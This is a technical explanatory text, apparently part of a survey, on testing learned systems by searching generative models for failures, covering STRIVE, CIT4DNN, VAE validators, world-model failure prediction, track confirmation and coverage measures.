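Freeing the adversary mattered less than this explanation suggests. Rempe and colleagues also ran the search without L_init, once with the adversary freed and once with every car held equally to the prior. Against a rule-based planner, the search caused collisions in 34.6% of scenes with the adversary freed and in 30.5% with equal weights. Equal weights made the adversary's behaviour far more likely under the prior, and Rempe and colleagues note that this setting can produce collisions in more ordinary traffic. It suits a tester who would accept slightly fewer collisions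 in return for more believable ones.

The prior can also make the search miss failures. STRIVE had difficulty producing a parked car that pulls out into the road because such movements, though they happen in real traffic, were rare in the training data.

### Comparison with a search that had no traffic prior

Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a method called Bicycle after its steering formula. Bicycle picks one car in advance and adjusts its accelerations directly, without the traffic model. In this comparison, the planner's car replayed its recorded path. The table covers the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision. All rows except the last describe the adversary.

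| Measure | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Left the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from nearest recorded path (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Negative log-likelihood under the traffic prior | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Program found a way to avoid the collision | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE did better on every measure, but the measures are not equally good evidence. The likelihood score comes from the same prior that STRIVE uses in its search, so it favours STRIVE. The test of whether the collision was avoidable uses the same traffic model, and the recorded paths come from the data on which Rempe and colleagues trained that model. Acceleration and leaving the drivable area are more independent measures, and they support the claim that STRIVE's adversaries drive more plausibly, though no panel of people rated the scenes.

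The likelihood score is also a weak measure of realism. In a later experiment with the full method, the cars not involved in the collision had an average score of 341, although the search had kept them close to their recorded paths. So ordinary driving can score about as badly as STRIVE's colliding cars did here.

Because the comparison leaves out scenes where only one method succeeded, it cannot show which failures the traffic prior caused STRIVE to miss.

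### Testing whether a collision was avoidable

If other cars box in the planner's car from every side, no planner could avoid the collision, so it is a false failure. STRIVE checks for such cases with a second search. It keeps the other cars on nearly the same paths and adjusts the code for the planner's car to find a path that avoids other cars, stays on the drivable area and remains likely under the prior. If the search finds no such path, STRIVE discards the scene.

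With the rule-following planner, STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4% of the scenes it worked on, compared with 1.2% before it changed them. The second search found an escape in 86.8% of those collisions. To check this test, Rempe and colleagues ran the planner with many different settings. When the search had found an escape, the planner avoided the collision with 29.8% of the settings on average, compared with 11.8% when the search had not.

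The test therefore separates easier scenes from harder ones, but it makes mistakes in both directions. It discards some avoidable collisions, which hides possible weaknesses in the planner. The second search can also find an escape that no real driver would, because it knows what the other cars will do. In one scene, its solution was to stay out of the roundabout where the collision would later happen. A stricter test would let the planner's car react only after the danger becomes visible.

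### Covering rare codes on purpose

Limiting a search to common latent codes leaves rare ones untested. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) tests chosen regions of the latent space, including very rare ones. It spreads test inputs evenly over a region before running the models on them, so it does not look for failures as it goes.

The tester chooses a range of probability, which the tool converts into a range of code lengths. The rarest region that Dola and colleagues tested lies outside the central 99.99% of lengths but inside the central 99.9999%, so it contains only unusually short and unusually long codes. For a 32-number code, the short ones would have lengths of about 2.6 to 3.1 and the long ones about 8.5 to 9.3, still well below 12.

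The tool then divides each number in the code into 20 intervals of equal probability. It builds a set of codes in which every possible combination of intervals for any three numbers appears at least once. In the rarest region for MNIST, this took about 16,000 codes and 74 seconds. Random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes in an hour, but only about 158,000 fell in the region, and these covered 88% of the combinations.

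Dola and colleagues ran pairs of trained models on the images and counted a fault when the two disagreed. Three of the datasets are for classifiers. The other two, TaxiNet and Udacity, are for models that estimate an aircraft's heading on a runway and a car's steering angle in a simulator. For these two, a disagreement counted as a fault only if the outputs had opposite signs and differed by more than 5% of the output range. The common region in the table is the central 99% of code lengths.

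| Dataset | Faults in the common region | Faults in the rarest region |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 768 of 14,658 (5.2%) | 3,145 of 16,073 (19.6%) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 4,341 of 17,777 (24.4%) | 4,953 of 18,366 (27.0%) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 5,537 of 29,702 (18.6%) | 7,320 of 29,717 (24.6%) |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 1,739 of 13,504 (12.9%) | 2,626 of 15,446 (17.0%) |
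| Udacity (simulated driving) | 1,567 of 26,028 (6.0%) | 1,559 of 26,071 (6.0%) |

Faults were more common among rare codes in four of the five datasets, but the increase varied widely. The fault rate nearly quadrupled for MNIST, rose only slightly for clothing and did not change for simulated driving. A tester therefore cannot assume that rare codes always reveal more faults, or that a search limited to common codes misses the same share of faults in every system.

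It is also unclear how many of the extra faults are real. Two models may disagree because one has made a mistake or because the image is too distorted to have a correct answer. Dola and colleagues checked the realism of their images only in the common region, and they expect that codes too far out will produce images that no longer resemble the training data. The increase for MNIST could come from more model mistakes, more invalid images, or both. To find out, a tester could have people judge whether sampled images from each region are valid, then compare fault rates among only the valid ones.

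## Checking that the failures found are real

Before counting a candidate failure from the search, a tester should check that the input is valid, that the expected answer is still right, and that the failure recurs in a trusted simulator or on the real system. Checking in this order saves work, because an invalid input has no right answer to check, and if the agent's answer was correct, there is no failure to reproduce.

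The difficulty of each check depends on the system. An image classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so the hard checks are validity and the expected answer. For a robot or a driving program, explicit rules can settle much of the validity check. The expected answer depends on whether any agent could have succeeded, which STRIVE's avoidability test is designed to determine. Recurrence is harder to check than it is for a classifier, because the same scene can end differently from one run to the next.

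### How validators use reconstruction error

Riccio and Tonella define validity by human judgment, but a search can produce thousands of images, so testers often use an automated validator to sort them. Both validators in their study rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE encodes an image x and decodes the result into a reconstruction x̂. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the two, (1/d) Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², where d is the number of pixel values. Because the VAE learned to reconstruct only its training images, this error is usually larger for unfamiliar ones.

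One of the validators, SelfOracle, rejects an image when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors on the training images. The tester then chooses what share of familiar images SelfOracle may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%.

The other validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, comes from *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021). Its decoder returns a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ for each pixel value xᵢ. DAIV scores the original image by its probability density under the distribution these define. For a normal distribution, the logarithm of that density is −Σᵢ[(xᵢ − μᵢ)²/(2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ] plus a constant, so a given difference between xᵢ and μᵢ lowers the score less where σᵢ is large.

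DAIV also needs a dataset of images that are certainly outside the classifier's domain, such as clothing for a classifier of handwritten digits. It tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, a score that is high only if both kinds of mistake are rare. With real digits and clothing, each kind of mistake occurred less than 2% of the time. But a tester needs to tell readable altered digits from unreadable ones, which is harder than telling digits from clothing.

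### Comparing the validators with people

Riccio and Tonella collected failures from five test generators. DeepXplore changes an image's brightness or covers parts of it, and DLFuzz adds faint noise. SINVAD changes the numbers in a latent code one at a time, and Feature Perturbations changes the output of a generator's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define the lines.

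The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit dataset. All except DeepJanus, which cannot represent ImageNet photographs, also produced 20 for ImageNet. Every digit image started from the class 5 and every ImageNet image from the class pizza, so the results may not hold for other classes.

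Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people through an online work platform and showed each image to two of them. Each person chose the class the image showed or said it showed none. The researchers discarded images when the two people disagreed about validity, and the table covers only the 914 of 1,080 images that remained. Its last column gives the share of valid images that people still assigned to the original class.

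| Dataset | Generator | Assessors agreed | Valid to people | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 93 | 75 (81%) | 28 | 33 | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 99 | 99 (100%) | 40 | 99 | 99% |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 96 | 96 (100%) | 94 | 96 | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 94 | 93 (99%) | 86 | 94 | 54% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 96 | 96 (100%) | 92 | 96 | 93% |
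| SVHN | DeepXplore | 68 | 52 (77%) | 27 | 67 | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 73 | 70 (96%) | 73 | 73 | 50% |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 74 | 67 (90%) | 74 | 74 | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 75 | 61 (81%) | 74 | 75 | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 76 | 46 (61%) | 0 | 1 | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 20 | 18 (90%) | 20 | 20 | 94% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 | 20 | 95% |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 10 | 6 (60%) | 10 | 10 | 83% |
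| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 20 | 20 (100%) | 20 | 20 | 100% |

On average, the validators agreed with people on 78% of images, which Riccio and Tonella describe as a good match. But people judged 819 of the 914 images valid, so a validator that accepted everything would average 88%. The 95 images that people judged invalid are a better test of whether a validator can screen out false failures. DAIV rejected 40 of them, along with 216 valid images. SelfOracle rejected 29, along with 107 valid images.

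The ImageNet pictures from SINVAD show how a validator can let false failures through. Both validators accepted all 20 pictures. The assessors agreed on only ten and judged six of those valid, or 60%. The share for all 20 could be between 30% and 80%, depending on how one counts the other ten. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such a varied collection learns so many small visual features that it can reconstruct almost any picture. The validators measure only how well the VAE can rebuild the pixels, so they accepted even the images in which people saw a meaningless patchwork.

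The validators made the opposite error on DeepJanus's house numbers. DAIV rejected all 100, and SelfOracle accepted only one, which people judged invalid. Yet people could read 61% of the images on which they agreed with one another, so a tester who relied on either validator would have discarded 46 readable images. DeepJanus draws digits in black and white, and they look very different from the colour photographs used to train the VAEs. The loss was small, because only about four of the 46 still showed the original digit.

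On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, both validators did worse than chance. They accepted all 18 images that people found unreadable and rejected at least 60 of the 75 that people could read. DeepXplore's brightness change turns some digits almost entirely black or white, and a nearly blank image is probably easy to reconstruct. Its other changes leave the digit readable but disturb the background, which is completely black in every training image.

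Background noise also helps explain why Dola and colleagues found so many invalid tests in their earlier study. They ran DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third pixel-based generator, DeepConcolic, on eight models that classify digits. Their validator rejected 42% of the images on average and every image from DeepConcolic, but they did not ask people to look at the images. When Riccio and Tonella applied the same validator to DLFuzz's handwritten digits, it rejected 59 of 99 images, although people judged all 99 valid. The 42% is therefore better evidence of how often these generators leave the training distribution than of how often they produce unreadable images.

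Dola and colleagues also added the validator's score to the search objective. For handwritten digits, this produced more than five times as many failures that the validator accepted. But the same VAE guided the search and judged the results, which favours the method, just as STRIVE's own prior favoured STRIVE. Having a different validator or people judge the final failures avoids this circularity.

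### Why a model can give foreign images a high likelihood

A validator can also reject any input to which a generative model assigns a low likelihood. Dola and colleagues tried this with PixelCNN++, which predicts an image one pixel at a time and so gives the whole image an explicit probability. It rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of the digits made for three of the classifiers and fewer than 1% of those made for the fourth. The number of tests classified as invalid therefore depends heavily on which model the validator uses.

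A generative model can also assign higher likelihoods to images from an unrelated dataset than to new images from the dataset it was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the likelihood of photographs of house numbers. It used bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x)/d, for which a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and every bit doubles the density. A validator that required a minimum likelihood would accept the house numbers more readily than the CIFAR-10 photographs.

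A VAE and a PixelCNN showed the same pattern. It also appeared with other pairs of datasets, such as when a model trained on clothing was tested on handwritten digits. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues show that, for one class of models, the means and variances of the datasets and the shape of the learned density can explain the difference. For example, suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. Since −x²/2 averages −0.5 on the training data and −0.125 on the foreign data, the foreign data score higher just because they lie closer to the centre. These small differences add up over thousands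 of pixel values.

Two replies suggest ways to correct the score. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point out that a model's ordinary samples come from its typical set. As with latent codes, this set need not include the points of highest density. Their test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and flags the input if its likelihood is either too high or too low. The test detected the foreign datasets in several of the difficult cases from the earlier paper.

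The other reply, *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), finds that likelihood falls as images become more complex. Simple images can therefore get a high likelihood even if they are unrelated to the training data. Correcting the likelihood with an estimate of each image's complexity made it much better for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution.

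Both corrections target images from a different dataset, but a failure search often produces damaged versions of familiar images. A tester would still need to compare the corrected scores with human judgments. Dola and colleagues knew about the likelihood problem and chose MNIST and SVHN because models trained on them don't have it, so their validator's low error rates may not carry over to datasets such as CIFAR-10.

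### Whether the expected answer is still right

People judged 90% of the house-number images SINVAD generated to be valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit, a 5. Of the 74 images on which the assessors agreed, only about six showed a readable 5 that the classifier got wrong. In the other valid images, the 5 had become a different digit, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer.

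Searching a latent space makes this error likely. The search looks for any change that alters the classifier's answer, and the latent space contains every digit. If the classifier is accurate, turning a 5 into a real 6 may be the easiest way to make it answer 6. DLFuzz's faint noise can rarely turn one digit into another, and its handwritten digits kept their labels 99% of the time. Riccio and Tonella suggest combining the approaches by generating new images in latent space, validating them, and using them as starting points for small pixel changes.

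Some apparent label changes may be reading errors by the assessors. They judged that only half of DLFuzz's altered house numbers kept their labels, although the noise it added was slight. House-number photographs are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits. Mixing unaltered originals into the images that assessors judge would show how often they misread the originals.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo reached a more favourable conclusion about their own method. *SINVAD* (2020) proposed searching a VAE's latent space as a source of plausible images, and their later article *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (2024) reports that this space matches people's sense of which inputs are realistic. Riccio and Tonella's results for digits are consistent with that, since people recognized nearly all of SINVAD's digits. But a realistic image can still be a false failure, for example if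 it shows a 1 and the tester expects the answer 5.

The poor ImageNet result is weak evidence about SINVAD's own VAE, because Riccio and Tonella replaced it with a GAN called BigGAN for that dataset. Feature Perturbations also used BigGAN, and people judged that all 20 of its pictures were valid and kept their labels. Riccio and Tonella think SINVAD did worse because Feature Perturbations keeps the generator's internal values within the range seen in training and SINVAD does not.

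A later benchmark applied a limit of this kind to every generator it tested, but most of the reported failures were still not confirmed. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compared VAEs, GANs and a diffusion model using the same search program. For each generator and task, they drew 100 starting images and kept those to which the classifier gave the intended label. The program then altered the latent codes until the classifier's answer changed, for up to 250 rounds. Citing Riccio and Tonella's results, they had 364 people judge the images instead of using automatic validators, with two people judging each image.

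The table shows how many reported failures were both valid and still in the original class when the search changed the codes in larger steps.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
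| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

In total, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 reported failures, or 33%. With steps a tenth as large, they confirmed 271 of 715, or 38%. Larger steps therefore produced more real failures, but a slightly smaller share of the reported failures were real. No generator was best for every task. The diffusion model did worst on both kinds of digits, but it produced the most real failures on all three photographic tasks, where a text prompt also specified which object to draw.

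Maryam and colleagues agree with Riccio and Tonella that latent search often changes a digit's label, but they report fewer valid images, partly because they count differently. They divide the valid images by all reported failures, so images the assessors disagreed on lower the percentage, while Riccio and Tonella leave those images out. SINVAD's house numbers are 90% valid by Riccio and Tonella's method (67 of 74) and 67% valid by Maryam and colleagues' method (67 of 100). Counting does not explain the whole gap, since the benchmark's VAE reached only 39% on house numbers. The studies also used different classifiers, starting images and search programs.

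A tester with thousands of reported failures can have people judge a random sample. If a third of the failures are real, a sample of 100 estimates that share with a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. The judges can also make both checks by answering one question, as in Merabishvili and colleagues' truncation study: is the image a valid example of its original class?

### Confirming a world model's proposals in a simulator

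Running every candidate in a simulator can take too long when the agent acts over many steps. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a world model to choose which situations to simulate. The paper tests three agents: a program that parks a car, a simulated humanoid that must stay upright, and a simulated car that drives by camera. Each test starts from a configuration, a list of numbers that describes, for example, the parked cars or the shape of the track.

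The world model learns from the log of the agent's training, which records what the agent observed and did at each step and how each episode ended. For a new configuration, the model predicts several possible episodes without running the agent or the simulator. At each step t, it estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that this ending is a failure. The score of one predicted episode is Σₜ Sₜ₋₁dₜyₜ, where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted until step t. The configuration's score is the average over its predicted episodes.

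In the simplest search, the program ranks 3,000 configurations by this score, which takes about 30 seconds, and the simulator runs the top 50. When the search averaged ten world models and used the best method for each agent, the simulator confirmed an average of 14.5 new failures per 50 proposals for parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for the camera-driven car. The best rival predictors reached 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one new failure each for parking and the car, and at most four for the humanoid.

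Even at its best, fewer than half of the configurations the method proposed yielded a new failure, so testers should not count the world model's predictions as failures. Some proposals also repeated failures already in the training log. With one search method for the car, an average of 33 of the 36.8 confirmed failures per run were exact repeats. Testers can use the simulator to rule out failures that the world model wrongly predicted, but they will still miss real failures that the model ranked too low for anyone to simulate.

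Failures in an old log need the same check. Xu and colleagues re-ran thousands of logged configurations with the fully trained agents. The outcome changed in only 2% of the parking cases, 8% of the humanoid cases and 10% of the car cases. But failures are rare in these logs, so even these few changes affected a large share of them. About 60% of the recorded parking and humanoid failures became successes, as did nearly 40% of the car failures.

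Later training explains some of these changes, because the log includes failures from before the agent had finished learning. Chance also seems to play a part, since 439 of the humanoid's failures became successes but 406 successes became failures, which improvement alone would not produce. Xu and colleagues ran each proposal once and acknowledge that single runs are noisy. Running each proposal several times would let a tester report how often it leads to failure.

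### From a simulator to a test track

A failure that recurs in the simulator may still depend on the simulator's own errors. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a real car. The researchers used a short hand-written program, with no generative model, to describe a pedestrian who starts to cross, hesitates and walks on as a car turns right. The program randomly chose how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated.

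They simulated 1,294 cases and called a run unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so a pedestrian directly ahead at that distance would be only 0.4 metres from the bumper. About 2% of the runs were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the cases on a test track in California, using a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform and a car with the same driving software. In simulation, two of the seven had been unsafe, three safe but close to unsafe, and two clearly safe.

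| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of safe cases (93.3%) stayed safe. In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In two more runs of that case, the distances were 6.36 and 5.73 metres.

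Both simulated failures recurred, one with unsafe results in two of four runs and the other in three of four. A tester who tried the first case only once would have had about an even chance of dismissing a real failure as a false one. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, the chance of missing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5, this falls from 50% for one run to about 6% for four.

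The same case could also fail for different reasons. Fremont and colleagues replayed the recordings to find likely causes. They traced the collision to the driving software, which did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run of the same case, the software detected the pedestrian but alternated between giving way and driving on. Fixing only one of these problems would leave the other in place.

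Some of the variation came from the experiment. The researchers had to start the dummy by hand with a timer, and the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, apparently because the driving software does not behave identically each time, but these differences were smaller than those between simulation and track.

Track tests are labor-intensive. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. The choice of cases also affects the result. The researchers passed over another group of simulated failures, in which the pedestrian set off later, because the equipment could not easily reproduce them. The result of five unsafe runs in eight therefore comes from only two simulated failures, both chosen partly because they were practical to stage.

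## Finding out what the generator cannot produce

The checks described so far all start from a failure that the search has reported, so they cannot reveal a failure that the generator is unable to produce. To look for those, a tester has to start from real cases. The audit has four steps:

1. Before training the generator, hold back some real cases, including as many known failures as possible.
2. Try to reproduce each one through the generator, under the same limits that the failure search will use.
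3. Record which cases the generator cannot reproduce.
4. Look for what those cases have in common.

A tester should pick the known failures deliberately, because a random selection may contain none. For example, if one kind of situation makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen cases will not include it.

Holding back whole recordings or designs is also safer than holding back pieces of them. The Super Mario windows described earlier start one tile apart, so any held-back window would have near-copies in the training set. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, found a less obvious leak in a data file that joins ten recordings without marking where each one ends. Of the 9,961 training windows cut from that file, 352 contain the end of one recording and the start of the next. Such windows can carry part of a test recording into the training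 set.

If someone else trained the generator, the tester may not know which cases were in its training data. Singh could not find out which data the published version of his simulator was trained on, so he never described a test of it as held out. A tester in this position can use cases recorded after the generator was trained.

### Searching for the code of a known case

Inversion is the search for the latent code z that best reproduces a given case x, meaning the code that minimizes d(G(z), x), where d measures the difference between two situations. For images, d might be the average squared difference between pixels, and for kitchens, the number of tiles that differ. A program starts from a random code or an encoder's guess and keeps changing the code to reduce the difference. If it finds a permitted code with a difference of at most ε, the case is in the reachable set.

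If the program finds no such code, the case may still be reachable, because the program can get stuck at a code that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists elsewhere. Starting again from different codes reduces this risk. If each start has a 20% chance of leading to a good code, one attempt misses a reachable case 80% of the time, while 20 independent attempts all miss it about 1% of the time.

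A tester can measure how often the optimizer fails to reproduce situations that the generator can produce. The tester draws some codes, generates situations from them and runs the optimizer to reproduce those situations without access to the codes. If it fails on 30 out of 100, then its failure to reproduce a real situation is weak evidence that the generator cannot produce it. The test codes should include rare ones, which may be harder to recover.

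The opposite mistake is to let the optimizer use codes that the failure search will exclude. A 32-number code of length 12 might reproduce a case perfectly, but a search limited to codes shorter than 6.8 would never reach it. The audit also needs to include any repair step. In the kitchen study, repair rules out kitchens divided by a counter, even if the GAN produces them.

A close match can also omit the detail that causes the failure. A reproduced kitchen might have 149 of its 150 tiles right but lack the one counter that narrows a corridor. The tester should therefore run the agent in the reproduced situation and check that it fails in the same way.

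Bau, Zhu and colleagues did an early audit of this kind in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019). They used a network to label the objects in the training photographs and the generated images, then compared how often each object appeared in the two sets. A GAN trained on photographs of churches left out people, cars and fences. When they tried to reproduce individual photographs, they got similar scenes without the person or the fence. It is difficult to find an input to the whole generator that reproduces a photograph, so they looked for an input to its later layers instead. The later layers can produce anything the whole generator can, so an object missing even from these reconstructions is probably one the generator cannot produce.

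Hansen and Wang (2026) made a more recent comparison in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games. On ten of the training tasks, the model's encoder and decoder reconstructed video frames with a score of 38.3 decibels, where each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared pixel error. On ten new tasks, the score was 17.3 decibels, so the error was about 120 times as large.

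The new scenes were not unusually hard to encode. Four encoder-decoder pairs that other developers had trained on much larger datasets scored between 31 and 37 decibels on both groups of tasks. Hansen and Wang's own pair reached 38.0 decibels on the new tasks after further training on them.

Some of the bad reconstructions looked plausible. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Only a comparison with the original would reveal the error. This test encodes each frame once and does not search for a better code, so it can wrongly count a frame as one the decoder cannot produce.

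### Sorting the cases that the generator cannot reproduce

Several things can put a case out of reach, and a tester can often tell them apart:

- The training data may contain few or no similar cases, as with STRIVE, whose traffic recordings included no collisions. Counting similar examples in the data will show this.
- The limits on the search may be too tight. If so, the case becomes reproducible when the tester relaxes them.
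- The repair step may remove the feature that matters. The generator's output then matches the case before repair but not afterwards.
- The output format may have no way to express the case. A kitchen made from eight types of tile cannot have a wet floor.

A feature is a clue only if it is more common in the cases the generator could not reproduce than in those it could. For example, if nine of 12 unreproduced traffic scenes contain a parked car and 75 of 100 reproduced scenes do too, the parked car is not a clue, because the rate is 75% in both groups.

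### Precision, recall, density and coverage

Inverting cases one at a time is slow, so testers can also draw a large sample from the generator and compare it with a set of real cases. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reviews four common measures for this comparison. For images, a separate network first converts each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. Testers then draw a ball centred on each case, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbour in the same set, where k is usually 5.

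- Precision is the share of generated cases that lie inside at least one real case's ball.
- Recall is the share of real cases that lie inside at least one generated case's ball.
- Density counts how many real balls each generated case lies in, divides by k and averages the results.
- Coverage is the share of real cases whose ball contains at least one generated case.

Of these measures, recall and coverage are relevant to missed failures. A generated case far from everything else can distort recall, because its ball is huge and may contain many real cases that the generator cannot produce. Coverage avoids this by using only the balls around real cases.

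Unusual real cases can distort density in the same way. One generator trained on CIFAR-10 had a density of 2.47, although a perfect generator would score about 1. Salvy and colleagues found that the balls around 48,373 of the 50,000 real images contained no generated images. The balls around four odd photographs, including a camouflaged cat and an almost entirely grey picture of a ship, each contained more than 10,000 generated images.

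Their clipped versions limit how much any one case can contribute. Clipped density caps the radius of the ball around each real case at the median radius, and each generated case's score at 1. For the CIFAR-10 generator, clipped density fell to 0.00. Clipped coverage starts from (1/N) Σᵢ min(nᵢ/k, 1), where N is the number of real cases and nᵢ is the number of generated cases in the ball around real case i. A real case counts in full only if at least k generated cases lie in its ball, whereas ordinary coverage requires just one.

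Rescaling then gives both scores a direct meaning. A clipped coverage of 0.4 means that the sample covers the real data to the same degree as a set of 40% real cases and 60% useless ones. The best CIFAR-10 generators scored about 0.4, while a GAN trained on chest X-rays scored 0.03.

These measures all describe what a generator produces from random codes. A failure search can reach codes that random sampling almost never draws, so it may still find kinds of cases with low coverage. Inverting a few of the uncovered cases can show whether the search could reach them.

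### Why a high overall score can hide a missing class

Salvy and colleagues tested whether their measures detect a small missing class. The real set had 20,000 photographs from eight CIFAR-10 classes, and a matching set of 20,000 stood in for the generator's output. They then added up to about 25 photographs of trucks, or 0.125% of the set, to the real set only. Clipped coverage fell as they added trucks. Clipped density stayed the same, as it should, because the generated set had not become less realistic.

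This shows that the measure responds to a rare missing class when everything else matches perfectly. In an actual audit, the drop would be hard to detect. Leaving out 25 trucks lowers the score by only a few thousandths, while in a separate test with 50,000 images per set, the score's standard deviation across samples was as high as 0.008. A tester would also have no perfect generator to compare with, so they could not tell how much of the shortfall came from the missing trucks.

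A higher score does not always mean that the generator misses fewer kinds of case. When Salvy and colleagues truncated the codes of a GAN that generates bedrooms, clipped coverage rose as they lowered ψ from 1 to 0.7. The gain came from common kinds of bedroom, which had been thinly covered and were now fully covered. At ψ = 0.5, coverage fell, and many real bedrooms no longer had any generated image near them.

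The remedy is to calculate coverage separately for each class of case that matters, especially each known type of failure. Suppose a tester has 20 recordings of parked cars pulling out among 10,000 traffic scenes. If the generator covers none of the 20, overall coverage falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, but coverage of that class is zero. Even 20 recordings are informative, because a generator that could cover 14% or more of such cases would have less than a 5% chance of missing all 20.

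### Measuring coverage of known failures

To measure coverage of failures, a tester needs a reference set of failures that did not come from the generator. When the agent runs in a fast simulator, the tester can build this set by Monte Carlo simulation, which means running the agent under randomly drawn conditions until enough failures occur.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) used such reference sets to judge a generator that learns to produce failures directly. The generator outputs disturbances, such as errors in sensor readings. The program first simulates random disturbances and measures how close each run comes to failure. It then trains a diffusion model on the runs that came closest, uses the model to generate disturbances meant to come closer still, and repeats until enough of the disturbances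 cause failures.

One test system is a program that lands a simulated spacecraft and fails if the spacecraft touches down outside the landing pad. Collecting the reference set of 1,000 failures took two billion simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. About 67% of the diffusion model's disturbances caused failures, and its coverage of the reference set was 0.88. A rival method, adaptive stress testing, caused failures 91% of the time, so a tester who counted only failures would have chosen it. But its coverage was only 0.03 because it kept finding similar failures.

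*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* extends the approach to an intersection where a second car can arrive from any of four directions. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* then compresses each 1,000-step diffusion model into a single-step model that runs about 90 times as fast. The table gives the size of each reference set and how well the two versions covered it.

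| Second car arrives from | Simulations run | Failures found | Failures per million runs | Coverage, 1,000 steps | Coverage, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 22 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| South | 707 million | 1,028 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Failures were about 520 times as frequent when a car came from the north as when one came from the south. Failures with cars from the north therefore dominated the training data of the single model described earlier, which missed the other failures.

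The same imbalance would hide the problem in an overall score. If the second car is equally likely to come from each direction, the north accounts for 87% of all failures and the south for 0.2%. Weighting the four 1,000-step scores by these shares gives an overall coverage of 0.873. If the model produced no southern failures, coverage would fall only to 0.872. The overall score would also hide the weak result for the west.

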